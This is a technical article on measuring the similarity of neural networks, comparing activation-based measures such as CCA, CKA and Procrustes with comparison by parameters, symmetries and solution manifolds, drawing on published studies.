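# Comparing Neural Networks by Their Parameters

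## What there is to compare in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, which training adjusts until the network does its job. Two training runs rarely produce the same numbers, even when the resulting networks work about equally well, so people often need to know how alike two networks are. An interpretability researcher who has replaced part of a model with a simpler description needs to know whether the replacement computes the same thing. A company that publishes a model may suspect that a competitor's product began as a copy of it. Others compare networks to study learning, or to check how well a small network has learned to behave like a large one.

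The usual way to compare two neural networks is to feed them the same inputs and compare their activations. Another way is to compare their parameters directly, without using any inputs. The two methods can give opposite results for the same pair of networks, and a very small network is enough to show why.

### Parameters, activations and function

In a feed-forward network, values pass in one direction, from input to output. With a single layer of hidden units in between, each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to the result. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write this as

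f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of unit j, bⱼ is its bias and aⱼ its outgoing weight. All the w, b and a together are the parameters, usually collected in one long vector θ. The number of units and the choice of σ belong to the architecture, which the designer fixes before training.

For example, a network with one input and two hidden units could use ReLU for σ. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. If the first unit has w₁ = 1, b₁ = 0, a₁ = 1 and the second has w₂ = 1, b₂ = −1, a₂ = −1, these six parameters give the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is 0 for negative x, rises to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x.

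For the inputs −1, 0.5 and 2, the first hidden unit takes the values 0, 0.5 and 2, and the second takes 0, 0 and 1. These values are called activations. A table of them, with one row per input and one column per unit, is called the network's representation of those inputs. The outputs are 0, 0.5 and 1, which give three points on the graph of the function. The function is the whole graph, including the points for all other inputs.

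A network's parameters determine its function and its activations on any given inputs. Drawing conclusions about the parameters from the function or the activations is much less reliable, as three small edits show.

If we multiply w₁ and b₁ by 100 and divide a₁ by 100, the first unit's activations become 0, 50 and 200. The function does not change, because ReLU(100x) = 100 · ReLU(x).

If we exchange the two outgoing weights in the original network, so that a₁ = −1 and a₂ = 1, every hidden activation stays the same on every input, but the network computes the negative of the original function.

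We could also add a third unit to the original network, ReLU(x − 3), with an outgoing weight of 10. This unit is zero on all three test inputs, so the two networks give the same outputs there. The activations of the other two units also match. At x = 4, however, the original network outputs 1 and the enlarged one outputs 11.

Trained networks can also match in function without matching in activations, and vice versa. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two binary inputs is on. They summarised each network's activations by the inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs. Widened networks that implemented exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated summaries, and networks that implemented different functions could have highly correlated ones.

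### What a similarity measure ignores

A similarity measure takes two networks, or two things computed from them, and returns a number. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) also counts distances as similarity measures, since a small distance means a high similarity. For activations, the measure is a function m(R, R′) of two activation tables, R and R′, computed on the same inputs.

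Every such measure ignores some differences. A measure is invariant to a group of transformations if applying any of them to either table leaves the score unchanged: m(R, R′) = m(φ(R), φ′(R′)) for all φ and φ′ in the group. Most measures are invariant to reordering the columns, because hidden units have no natural order. They differ in which other transformations they ignore. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of units that correlate most across two networks, is invariant to any invertible linear transformation of the activations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares which inputs have similar activations in each network, is invariant to rotations and uniform rescaling but not to every linear transformation.

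One has to settle what a comparison is for before choosing a measure. A measure that is invariant to a transformation cannot detect differences produced by that transformation, and an invariance that suits activations may be useless elsewhere. *DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025) examines applying activation measures directly to the weight matrices of language models. CCA and the linear form of CKA return the same score for any two orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect their input. Weight matrices in language models are often close to orthogonal, and for those the score carries no information.

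### Two questions

Representation similarity is measured on a fixed set of inputs X, at a chosen layer in each network. The two networks encode X alike if some permitted transformation φ maps the first network's representation R exactly or approximately onto the second's, R′. The score depends on X, the layers and the permitted transformations, so it may change even if the networks stay the same.

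Two networks are intrinsically similar if they are alike as objects. This similarity is defined in terms of their parameter settings θ and θ′ and their architectures, without reference to any inputs.

Behavioural similarity, which is how alike the outputs are on a chosen set of inputs, falls on the first side of this distinction. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn in the preprint of their survey that high agreement on one set of inputs does not establish agreement in general, since those inputs may have been easy to classify. The unit that becomes active only above x = 3 is an extreme case.

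Similar activations are not reliable evidence of similar weights either. Min and Wang give a reason specific to transformers, the architecture of current language models. Each layer adds its result to its input and passes the sum on. Neighbouring layers therefore receive similar inputs, and their activations can be similar even if their weight matrices have little in common.

The phrase "intrinsic similarity" comes from Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2019), in *Paradox in Deep Neural Networks*, who compared hundreds of image classifiers in pairs. Within each layer, they paired the two networks' kernels (the small weight filters of a convolutional network) one-to-one by highest correlation, then averaged the correlations. They noted that no established technique existed at the time. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian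 and Statistical Manifolds*, use "intrinsic geometry" differently, to mean distances measured along the surface that a network's activations form.

### Four senses of "alike as objects"

"Alike as objects" is still too loose to test. It can mean at least four things:

1. The networks compute the same function: f(θ, x) = f(θ′, x) for every possible input x.
2. The networks have the same parameters up to symmetry: some change that never alters the function, such as reordering the hidden units, turns θ into θ′.
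3. The weights have similar statistics: some summary, such as the histogram of the weights in each layer, comes out nearly the same for both.
4. The networks have a common origin: both descend by further training from one earlier set of parameters, or one descends from the other.

The strictest way to compare the behaviour of two networks is to ask whether they compute the same function. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) uses the usual name for this, functional equivalence, and calls the set of all parameter settings that share a function a functional equivalence class. Functional equivalence is a yes-or-no property that requires no data, but any graded score of similarity contains a weighting of inputs, even if nobody collected a dataset. This is because two functions that agree on some inputs and differ on others are close or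 far apart depending on how much each input counts.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the exact condition for the second sense. A symmetry is a transformation g of the parameters with f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x and every setting θ. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights is a symmetry. In the small network above, with the parameters listed as (w₁, b₁, a₁, w₂, b₂, a₂), the swap changes (1, 0, 1, 1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1, 1, 0, 1). The cosine similarity of these two lists is 0, the value for unrelated directions, even though the two networks differ only in the order of their hidden units and give the same output for every input.

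Networks that are equal up to symmetry compute the same function, but the converse can fail. Suppose the small network has a third hidden unit with an outgoing weight of zero. That unit's incoming weight and bias can take any values, say 1 and −3 in one copy and 1 and 7 in another. Both copies compute the same function, but no combination of reordering and positive rescaling turns one into the other. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) contains a proof that, under certain conditions, deep ReLU networks that compute the same function have the same parameters up to those two operations. One could also count changing a unit's incoming weights when its outgoing weight is zero as a symmetry, as Theiss and colleagues in effect do with their longer catalogue, although the same change need not preserve the function at other settings. Whether two networks are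 equal in the second sense therefore depends on which symmetries one counts.

Statistics of the weights are a weaker basis for comparison. Swapping the outgoing weights 1 and −1 in the small network flipped the sign of the function but left the histogram of every layer unchanged. Rescaling the first unit by 100 produced a very different histogram without changing the function. Similar statistics may still be informative about how two networks were trained or what kind of solution they reached, but they don't show whether the networks compute the same function.

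Common origin, unlike the rest, is a fact about the networks' history. Two networks descended from the same one still share that origin however much later training changes them, and their parameters can only provide evidence of it. Networks with a common origin need not behave alike, as the classifiers of Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner show. They trained one network, N1, on the ImageNet photographs and then trained copies of it a little further on distorted versions of the images, such as ones with altered contrast or added noise. They then recorded each network's accuracy under eight kinds of distortion and correlated these profiles between networks. N1 and the copy trained on altered brightness curves (gamma correction) were 99% alike in both weights and profile, but many other pairs within the family had nearly identical weights and uncorrelated profiles. N2, which they trained separately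 with distorted images from the start, performed about as well as the copy of N1 trained on all eight distortions, although the two networks' weights were very different.

Some of that mismatch may come from how the networks were measured. Correlation ignores a kernel's overall scale and average level, either of which can affect the function, and the average leaves out the final, fully connected layer. A profile of accuracies describes a function only coarsely, since two networks can score the same but misclassify different pictures. The case still distinguishes the fourth sense from the first, because networks of one family gave measurably different results.

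### A yardstick for the methods

Researchers have studied comparison by parameters far less systematically than comparison by activations. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues covers representational measures and functional measures, which compare outputs, mainly for classifiers. Weights are outside its scope, though an appendix to their preprint briefly mentions a few methods that compare weight matrices.

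*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, May 2026) is a paper in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to break trained networks into parts that people can understand. It sets out three usable requirements for a similarity measure.

The comparison should be independent of data, so that the score depends on the models and not on the choice of inputs. The main worry is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A test set without the trigger will miss it.

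A comparison score should be invariant to symmetries. If the function is the same, the score should not depend on whether a mechanism sits in one neuron or many, or in one layer or several.

It should also be tractable for large networks. That excludes computation that grows exponentially with the size of the network, and reliance on random sampling, where halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

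Familiar methods each fail at least one of these three demands. The cosine between two flattened lists of weights needs no data and takes almost no computation, but as the example of the swapped units showed, it can be 0 for two networks that compute the same function. Comparing outputs handles the symmetries correctly but depends on the inputs. Comparing activations also depends on the inputs, and symmetries can distort the result. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that no measure appears to meet all three demands for contemporary networks. This is a judgement rather than a theorem, and it is worth testing against each of the other methods. Their own proposal, tensor similarity, is a cosine between the weight tensors of networks that compute polynomials, so using it requires changing the architecture.

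The three demands also suit some senses of intrinsic similarity better than others. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues wrote them for comparing functions, and they count two models as equivalent when one model's function is a positive multiple of the other's. For a classifier, such a multiple does not change the top answer but can change the network's confidence in it. A test of common origin has different requirements. It should still work after the units are reordered, since anyone hiding a copy could reorder them in minutes. It also must not give a perfect score to every pair that computes the same function, because then it could not tell a copy from a network that learned the same function independently.

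## How activations are compared and what the score depends on

Two activation tables, R and R′, can be compared only if their rows list the same n inputs in the same order, but they may have different numbers of units, p and p′. Most methods first subtract each column's mean so that a unit's constant offset does not affect the score.

Suppose a layer has two ReLU units, which take the values 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0 on four inputs. The two sets of values are uncorrelated and have the same variance. A copy of the network scales the first unit up by ten and divides its outgoing weight by ten. The copy computes the same function, but its first unit takes the values 10, 10, 0, 0. Whether the two networks' representations count as the same depends on the measure.

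### CCA and SVCCA

CCA computes a weighted sum of the units' activations in each network, using the weights that make the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then repeats this with new sums that must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the narrower layer has no directions left. The score is usually the mean of the resulting correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on, or the mean of their squares.

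For the rescaled copy both correlations are exactly 1, because a weight a tenth as large undoes the rescaling. CCA can undo any other invertible linear map of the activations in the same way. There is a good argument for ignoring such maps, because if the next layer multiplies R by a weight matrix W, replacing R with RA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix A.

CCA is unstable when the activations barely vary in some directions, because a correlation between two traces of noise counts as much as one between the main directions. To address this, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) proposed a preliminary step in *SVCCA*. Singular value decomposition splits each table into uncorrelated directions, ordered by variance. SVCCA keeps the largest ones, enough to account for a set share of the variance, such as 99%, and runs CCA on those. Raghu and colleagues described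 the method as invariant to affine transformations (linear maps plus a shift). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) noted in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that this holds only if the transformation does not change which directions are kept. In the rescaled copy, the second unit carries just under 1% of the variance, so a 99% threshold would drop it.

A later variant, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), keeps all the directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of the activations.

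### CKA and Procrustes alignment

CKA does not try to match units at all. For each network, one takes the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, which gives an n-by-n table of how alike the network treats them. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two networks' tables, read as long lists of numbers. It has a shorter formula in terms of the units:

CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′ᵀR‖²_F / (‖RᵀR‖_F · ‖R′ᵀR′‖_F)

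where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating the activations leaves every dot product as it was, and multiplying them all by one number cancels out of the fraction. Rescaling a single unit does not cancel. For the copy, the formula gives 101 / (√2 · √10001), or about 0.71. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with another measure of likeness, most often a Gaussian function of the distance between two inputs' activations (the RBF kernel).

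Kornblith and colleagues showed that CCA and linear CKA both add up the squared overlaps between the principal directions of one table of activations and those of the other. CCA counts every overlap equally, while linear CKA multiplies each by the variances of the two directions. A few high-variance directions can therefore almost entirely determine a linear CKA score.

Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings one table as close as possible to the other. The squared distance that remains is

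min ‖R′ − RQ‖²_F = ‖R‖²_F + ‖R′‖²_F − 2‖R′ᵀR‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. A singular value decomposition of RᵀR′ gives the best Q directly, so no search is necessary. In its basic form the method needs layers of equal width, as Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino note, and it responds to overall scale. Dividing each table by its Frobenius norm beforehand removes the scale and puts the squared distance between 0 and 2.

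| Measure | Unchanged by any invertible linear map? | Unchanged by rotation? | Unchanged by uniform scaling? | Result for the rescaled copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| SVCCA | only if the same directions survive | yes | yes | 1, from one direction |
| Linear CKA | no | yes | yes | 0.71 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | no | yes | only after normalising | 0.45 (0 means identical) |

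CKA and Procrustes distance have the same invariances once the tables are normalised, but they can still give different results. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that when linear CKA is close to 1, the scaled Procrustes error must be small. When CKA is further from 1, the two measures can diverge, because CKA sums the squares of the singular values of R′ᵀR, while Procrustes sums the singular values without squaring them. Smaller shared directions therefore have more influence on Procrustes distance than on CKA.

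### When units outnumber inputs

Kornblith and colleagues' main objection to CCA applies to every measure that ignores all invertible linear maps. Suppose each layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and the rows of its table, R or R′, are linearly independent. For simplicity, suppose also that the layers have equal width. Adding rows to R and R′ can turn each into a square invertible matrix. Multiplying the inverse of the first matrix by the second gives an invertible A with RA = R′. The measure ignores A, so it must give R and R′ the same score against any third table. R and R′ could come from any two such layers, even one from a trained network and one full of random numbers, so the score carries no information.

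With three inputs, for example, each centred column sums to zero, so at most two columns can be linearly independent. Any two layers with two linearly independent units each therefore have a CCA score of 1, whatever the networks compute.

Using more inputs solves the problem for many layers, but some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images. Kornblith and colleagues found it odd that a comparison should need more examples than training did. They also gave an argument that applies regardless of the number of inputs. Scale affects gradient descent, which learns fastest along the directions with the most variance, and networks trained from different starting points end up with similar large principal components. A measure that ignores scale gives the same score to networks that match only in their large components and networks that match only in their small ones.

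### Matching layers across training runs

Kornblith and colleagues then tested the measures on a task with a plausible right answer. They trained ten convolutional networks of the same design from different random starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and counted how often the two were at the same depth. Excluding the output layer left nine candidates in each network, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

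Linear CKA identified the correct layer in 99.3% of cases, compared with 45.4% for linear regression of one layer on the other. The accuracy of CCA-based measures ranged from 1.4% (mean correlation) to 15.1% (SVCCA with squared correlations), and SVCCA did not recover the order of the layers at any threshold.

These figures did much to make CKA the standard measure, but the gap between measures is specific to that setting. In the same paper's appendix, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on the encoders of ten translation Transformers, whose layers have equal width, using 75,804 tokens as inputs. Every measure did far better than chance. On activations from the end of each sublayer, CCA with squared correlations scored 95.2% and linear CKA scored 73.6%.

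CKA's more lasting advantage may be that it can compare networks of different designs. The tables need only share their inputs, so a layer with 64 units can be compared with one with 512. Kornblith and colleagues compared convolutional networks with and without residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output) and found that their layers corresponded in an orderly way. As networks became deeper, the additional layers seemed to fit between the old ones. The other measures they tried did not show this. They also used CKA to find a problem in a network whose layers they had repeated eight times. More than half of its layers were very similar to the last one, and simple classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through. Comparing weights across such designs is much harder, because the parameters may not correspond to begin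 with.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Matching layers by depth rewards a measure for ignoring the random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices), so a measure could do well simply by being insensitive. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) therefore asked for both specificity, meaning that the score should stay the same under changes that do not matter, and sensitivity, meaning that it should move under changes that do.

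The test of specificity used a version of BERT, a language model, with 12 hidden layers. PWCCA failed because it gave a larger distance between the layer 7s of two models trained with different seeds than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. CKA did well, and Procrustes distance did moderately well, distinguishing layers once they were four or five layers apart.

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original layer exceeded a threshold, the usual distance between two models trained with different seeds. They also measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and chance was 50%. CKA distance exceeded the threshold only after 97% of the components were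 deleted and accuracy had fallen to 63%. Procrustes distance exceeded it at about 85% of components deleted and 70% accuracy, and PWCCA at about 55% deleted and 75% accuracy.

The measures differ in how they weight directions by variance. When two tables have the same principal directions and differ only in how far they extend along each, the Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences. CCA distance is zero however large the differences are, and CKA depends mostly on the few directions with the most variance. Ding and colleagues favoured Procrustes for its consistency. On a benchmark that combined seeds with deleted components, the rank correlation with the change in accuracy was 0.86 for Procrustes, 0.87 for PWCCA and 0.75 for CKA. On one that combined seeds with layer depth, CKA did slightly better than Procrustes.

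### Changing the score without changing the accuracy

CKA can also move a great deal when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered a table of activations and a copy in which some of the inputs' activations have all shifted by the same distance in one direction. They proved that, as the distance grows, linear CKA between table and copy tends to

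(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖mean of S‖² / mean squared length) · √d

Here S is the group of points that stays in place, ρ is its share of all points (at most half, though the result extends to larger shares), and d is an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. The shift makes no difference to the next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of the shift. It doesn't have to affect a classifier either. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Davari and colleagues moved the activations of one class away from the rest without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell towards zero, but a single linear classifier still sorted both the original and the shifted activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving one point out of ten thousand had the same effect on CKA, but only when the point moved very far.

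They then retrained a network to produce chosen patterns of CKA scores between its layers, with a penalty for departing from its original outputs. Test accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.5% when they pushed all layers towards high similarity, and to 85.4% when they pushed them all towards low similarity. They also produced patterns in the shape of a Christmas tree and a sword, at similar accuracy. Similar accuracy does not prove that the function stayed the same, and the activations did change, so the CKA scores were right to differ. But the results are a problem for anyone who uses the scores as evidence about behaviour.

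Davari and colleagues advised researchers to use several measures together and to say which notion of similarity each one captures, rather than abandon CKA. They granted that many applications may never encounter the problematic shifts, and saw the greatest risk when nobody knows how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models.

### Bias from small samples

With few inputs and many units, standard CKA is too high even for unrelated data. This is because the dot-product tables include each input's product with itself, which is large in both networks even if they have nothing in common. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation of the score for random activations, which reduces to p / (p + n + 1) when both layers have p units and there are n inputs. Two layers of 10,000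 random units would score about 0.91 on 1,000 inputs.

A debiased version of CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues had proposed in an update to their paper, corrects for these self-comparisons. Murphy and colleagues found that it stayed near zero for random matrices of any width. They also compared image classifiers with recordings from human brains. Shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images hardly lowered standard CKA, but the debiased score dropped to zero, as it should. With the recordings in their original order, the debiased score was slightly positive for brain scans (fMRI) but not for magnetic recordings (MEG). Murphy and colleagues recommend routinely running random and shuffled controls.

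Debiasing reduces the error but cannot remove it completely. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator, that is, a formula whose average over repeated samples equals the true value. Their alternative uses the same ingredients as CKA but subtracts where CKA divides. If k and h stand for the two networks' centred tables of dot products, the squared distance is

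⟨k, k⟩ + ⟨h, h⟩ − 2⟨k, h⟩

and this does have an unbiased estimator. Its variance shrinks as the numbers of inputs and units grow, at a rate that does not depend on how many dimensions the inputs have. The price is that the distance changes if one multiplies all of a network's activations by two. Xiong and colleagues do not claim that their distance is better in general, only that its error is easier to control.

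### No measure wins everywhere

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest evaluation so far, with six tests of 24 measures across 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two tests check whether networks with more similar accuracy or individual predictions also have more similar activations. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of models deliberately trained on different data: the groups differ in how many labels were random, whether the data contained a shortcut to the answer, or how much the inputs had been altered. The last checks whether layers further apart in a network score as less similar.

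Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which compares each input's nearest neighbours in the two networks, ranked first for vision, although few people use it. Procrustes distance always ranked in the top half.

Among ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in their seed, the correlation between CKA and the similarity of the models' predictions was only 0.30, and the best of the 24 measures reached 0.45. But CKA perfectly separated image classifiers trained with different shortcuts. Activations seem to reveal large differences in what networks have learned far better than small differences in what they output. ReSi uses only the last hidden layer in every test except the one on layer distance, so results might differ at other layers.

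### Inputs, layers and invariance

Even with better estimators, a score still depends on the choice of inputs. Xiong and colleagues define the true value of their distance as an average over a distribution of inputs, so changing the distribution changes the true value. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in that distribution adds nothing to the score, even with unlimited data.

Activations on ordinary inputs can still give some evidence of how models will differ on unusual ones. Ding and colleagues compared 100 BERT models with the same pretraining that differed only in the random seed for a short final training on a reasoning task. Their accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading sentences ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances between the models' activations on normal sentences had rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.57 with these differences in accuracy. The correlations were at most 0.24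 on two other difficult test sets when the pretraining seeds also varied, and below 0.1 for image classifiers tested on corrupted pictures.

The choice of layers matters even when both networks have the same design. In the translation Transformers, linear CKA matched 95.6% of sublayers when Kornblith and colleagues read the activations just after a step that rescales each channel, and 78.6% when they read them one step earlier. Networks of different depths have no agreed pairing of layers, so researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This inflates the result, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be high by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which re-examines the claim that models grow more alike as they get larger, proposes a calibration that works with any measure and accounts for both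 this effect and small-sample bias.

The ReSi benchmark shows how the choice of invariance affects the score. It includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they normalise the overall size of the activations. For a graph network, the normalised version had a correlation of 0.63 with the similarity of predictions, and the other version had −0.18. For BERT models trained with different amounts of random labelling, the version that kept the size separated the groups with a score of 0.86 out of 1, compared with 0.49 for the normalised version. Normalising size therefore removed a distraction in the first case but most of the evidence in the second, and it is impossible to tell from the activations alone which case applies.

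## How function, activations and weights come apart

A score computed from activations describes one stage of a network's computation, but the output also depends on the weights applied after that stage. In a two-layer network with no nonlinearity, one can work out both the activations and the effect of the later weights by hand, because the whole function is a product of two matrices.

### Same function, different activations, and the reverse

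Let W₁ and W₂ be the weight matrices of the two layers. An input x then produces the hidden activations W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. In network A, both matrices are the 2×2 identity, so the output equals the input. In network B, W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10), where diag(a, b) multiplies the first coordinate by a and the second by b. The second layer undoes the first, so B also returns every input unchanged.

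On the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), A's hidden activations are the inputs themselves. B's are (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1). Every column already has a mean of zero, so linear CKA between the two hidden layers is

(20² + 0.2²) / (√(2² + 2²) · √(200² + 0.02²)) ≈ 0.71

CCA is 1, because an invertible linear map takes one set of activations to the other. Because A's activations are spread evenly over its two units, no other choice of B's first layer could bring CKA below 1/√2, which is also about 0.71. With N units, the same construction can amplify one unit and shrink the rest, bringing CKA down to nearly 1/√N, or 0.1 for a hundred units, without changing the function.

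Network C has A's first layer and the negative of A's second layer. The hidden activations of A and C are identical, so CKA and CCA are both 1, but every output of C is the negative of A's. Applying CKA to the output layer also gives 1, because negating all the outputs does not change the dot product between any two of them.

Comparing raw weights can also be misleading. The cosine between flattened weights correctly ranks B (0.71) as more similar to A than C (0) is. But negating both of A's layers gives a network that computes the same function as A, and its cosine with A is −1. The product W₂W₁ correctly shows which of these networks compute the same function, since it is the identity for all of them except C. Networks with nonlinear layers have no such product to compare.

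### The set of optimal solutions

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom of this kind a two-layer linear network has. They assumed that training minimises the mean squared error and that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. Under these assumptions, they wrote down every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible loss. This set, called the solution manifold, does not depend on the learning algorithm.

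The formulas divide the input space into three parts. For example, suppose inputs have three coordinates and the target is the first one, x₁. The second coordinate, x₂, varies in the training data but does not affect the target. The third is zero in every training example. An optimal network must have W₂W₁ = (1, 0, z), where z can be any number because it is always multiplied by zero in training.

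The hidden layer must carry x₁ in some form, but it can also carry x₂ at any strength if the second layer discards it. For example, a network with hidden activations (x₁, 0) and one with (x₁, 10x₂) compute the same function if both output only the first unit. Yet on training inputs where either x₁ or x₂ is ±1 and the other coordinates are zero, linear CKA between their hidden activations is about 0.01. The hidden layer can even mix x₂ with x₁ in the same unit. If its activations are (x₁ + 10x₂, x₂), the second layer can still produce the right output by subtracting ten times the second unit from the first.

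Braun and colleagues distinguish four regions of the manifold. The general linear solutions make up the whole manifold, and each of the other three regions contains the solutions that minimise some further quantity. In the table, X holds the training inputs as columns, and the similarity table is the table of dot products from linear CKA, computed on the training inputs without centring.

| Region | Minimises, among optimal solutions | Function in unobserved directions | Similarity table |
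|---|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing further | free | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖²_F | zero | almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖²_F + ‖W₂‖²_F | free | unique |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖²_F + ‖W₂‖²_F | zero | unique |

To show how arbitrary the similarity table can be, Braun and colleagues used a task in which the network had to place 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories (alive, plant, vegetable and so on). They found optimal weights for which the hidden activations of the items formed the outline of an elephant. The table was highly structured, but its structure had nothing to do with the hierarchy. They call such representations task-agnostic.

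In the two minimum-norm regions, individual activations still look random because any rotation of the hidden layer is allowed. But the similarity table is always the same within each region, and Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. The table reflected the hierarchy under the minimum representation norm, while under the minimum weight norm it mixed the hierarchy with similarities among the input vectors.

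Let Ŷ be the best linear prediction of the training targets, with one column per input and singular value decomposition Ŷ = MNOᵀ. The table of dot products between the outputs is ŶᵀŶ, and the minimum-representation-norm similarity table is its matrix square root, ONOᵀ. This is why inputs with similar outputs tend to have similar hidden activations.

These differences between regions strongly affect the usual comparisons. Braun and colleagues compared networks as they drifted at random within a region, always at the lowest loss. They first used linear regression to predict one network's activations from another's. Success depended mainly on which regions the networks came from, and much less on whether they computed the same function. Task-agnostic networks predicted others well because, besides the relevant information, they carried irrelevant information, which task-specific networks could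 not predict. Correlations between similarity tables fluctuated unpredictably whenever a task-agnostic network was involved. They stayed constant between two task-specific networks, but even then a network with minimum weight norm did not perfectly match one with minimum representation norm that computed the same function.

### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Many solutions have the same training loss, so something else would have to favour the task-specific ones. Braun and colleagues ruled out better generalisation as the reason in these networks. Minimising the error on a second dataset only restricts W₂W₁ in directions that the first dataset left open, and many task-agnostic hidden layers remain possible.

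Robustness to noisy inputs does not single them out either. If independent noise with variance σ² disturbs each input coordinate, the expected loss is

(σ²/2) · ‖W₂W₁‖²_F + constant

Input noise passes through both layers, so its effect depends only on their product. Networks A and B have the same product, so the noise affects them equally. Input noise favours the least-squares solutions, which in the three-coordinate example are those with z = 0. It therefore constrains the function but leaves the hidden layer almost as unconstrained as before.

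Noise in the weights acts inside the network. If E₁ and E₂ are random errors in the two matrices, the output error includes W₂E₁x and E₂W₁x. Large readout weights amplify the first of these, and large hidden activations amplify the second. The remaining term, E₂E₁x, is equally large on average for every solution. With suitably scaled noise variances, the expected loss over P training inputs is, apart from a constant,

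(‖W₁X‖²_F + ‖W₂‖²_F) / 2P

which is smallest for exactly the solutions with minimum representation norm. On the four inputs used earlier, the sum in brackets is 6 for network A and about 300 for network B. The lowest value that any network with their function can reach is about 5.7. B pays a heavy price for errors in its weights because its first unit is very active and its second has a very large readout weight.

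### Simulations with ReLU networks

No one has a full description of the solution manifold for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues changed trained networks in ways known to preserve their behaviour. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, starting from small weights. The trained network's similarity table grouped the images by digit. They then optimised the weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit to stay the same for every training image.

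Keeping the predicted digits is a looser condition than keeping the function, but Braun and colleagues also produced a similarity table that no longer reflected the task using edits that leave the function unchanged. Edits of this type include rescaling units, duplicating them and adding units with no outgoing weight. Another edit changed the first-layer weights only in directions absent from the training images, which preserves the outputs on those images but not necessarily on other inputs.

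They applied each edit to networks trained from eight random starting points and measured the error on test images as they added noise. The results resembled the linear theory's predictions. Under input noise, only the networks with weights altered in unobserved directions got worse. Under parameter noise, those networks did as well as the originals, but the rescaled networks and the ones with useless extra units degraded faster. Duplication did less harm because the errors in the copies partly averaged out. With almost no noise, none of the edits raised the test error.

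These constructed examples prove that a ReLU network can have a misleading similarity table, but they do not show how often training produces one.

### How widely recurrent networks spread

Studies of recurrent networks have measured the variation that training itself produces. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, feeding its hidden activations from each step into the next. Neuroscientists train many of these networks on simple tasks as models of brain circuits, so they care whether two training runs produce the same mechanism.

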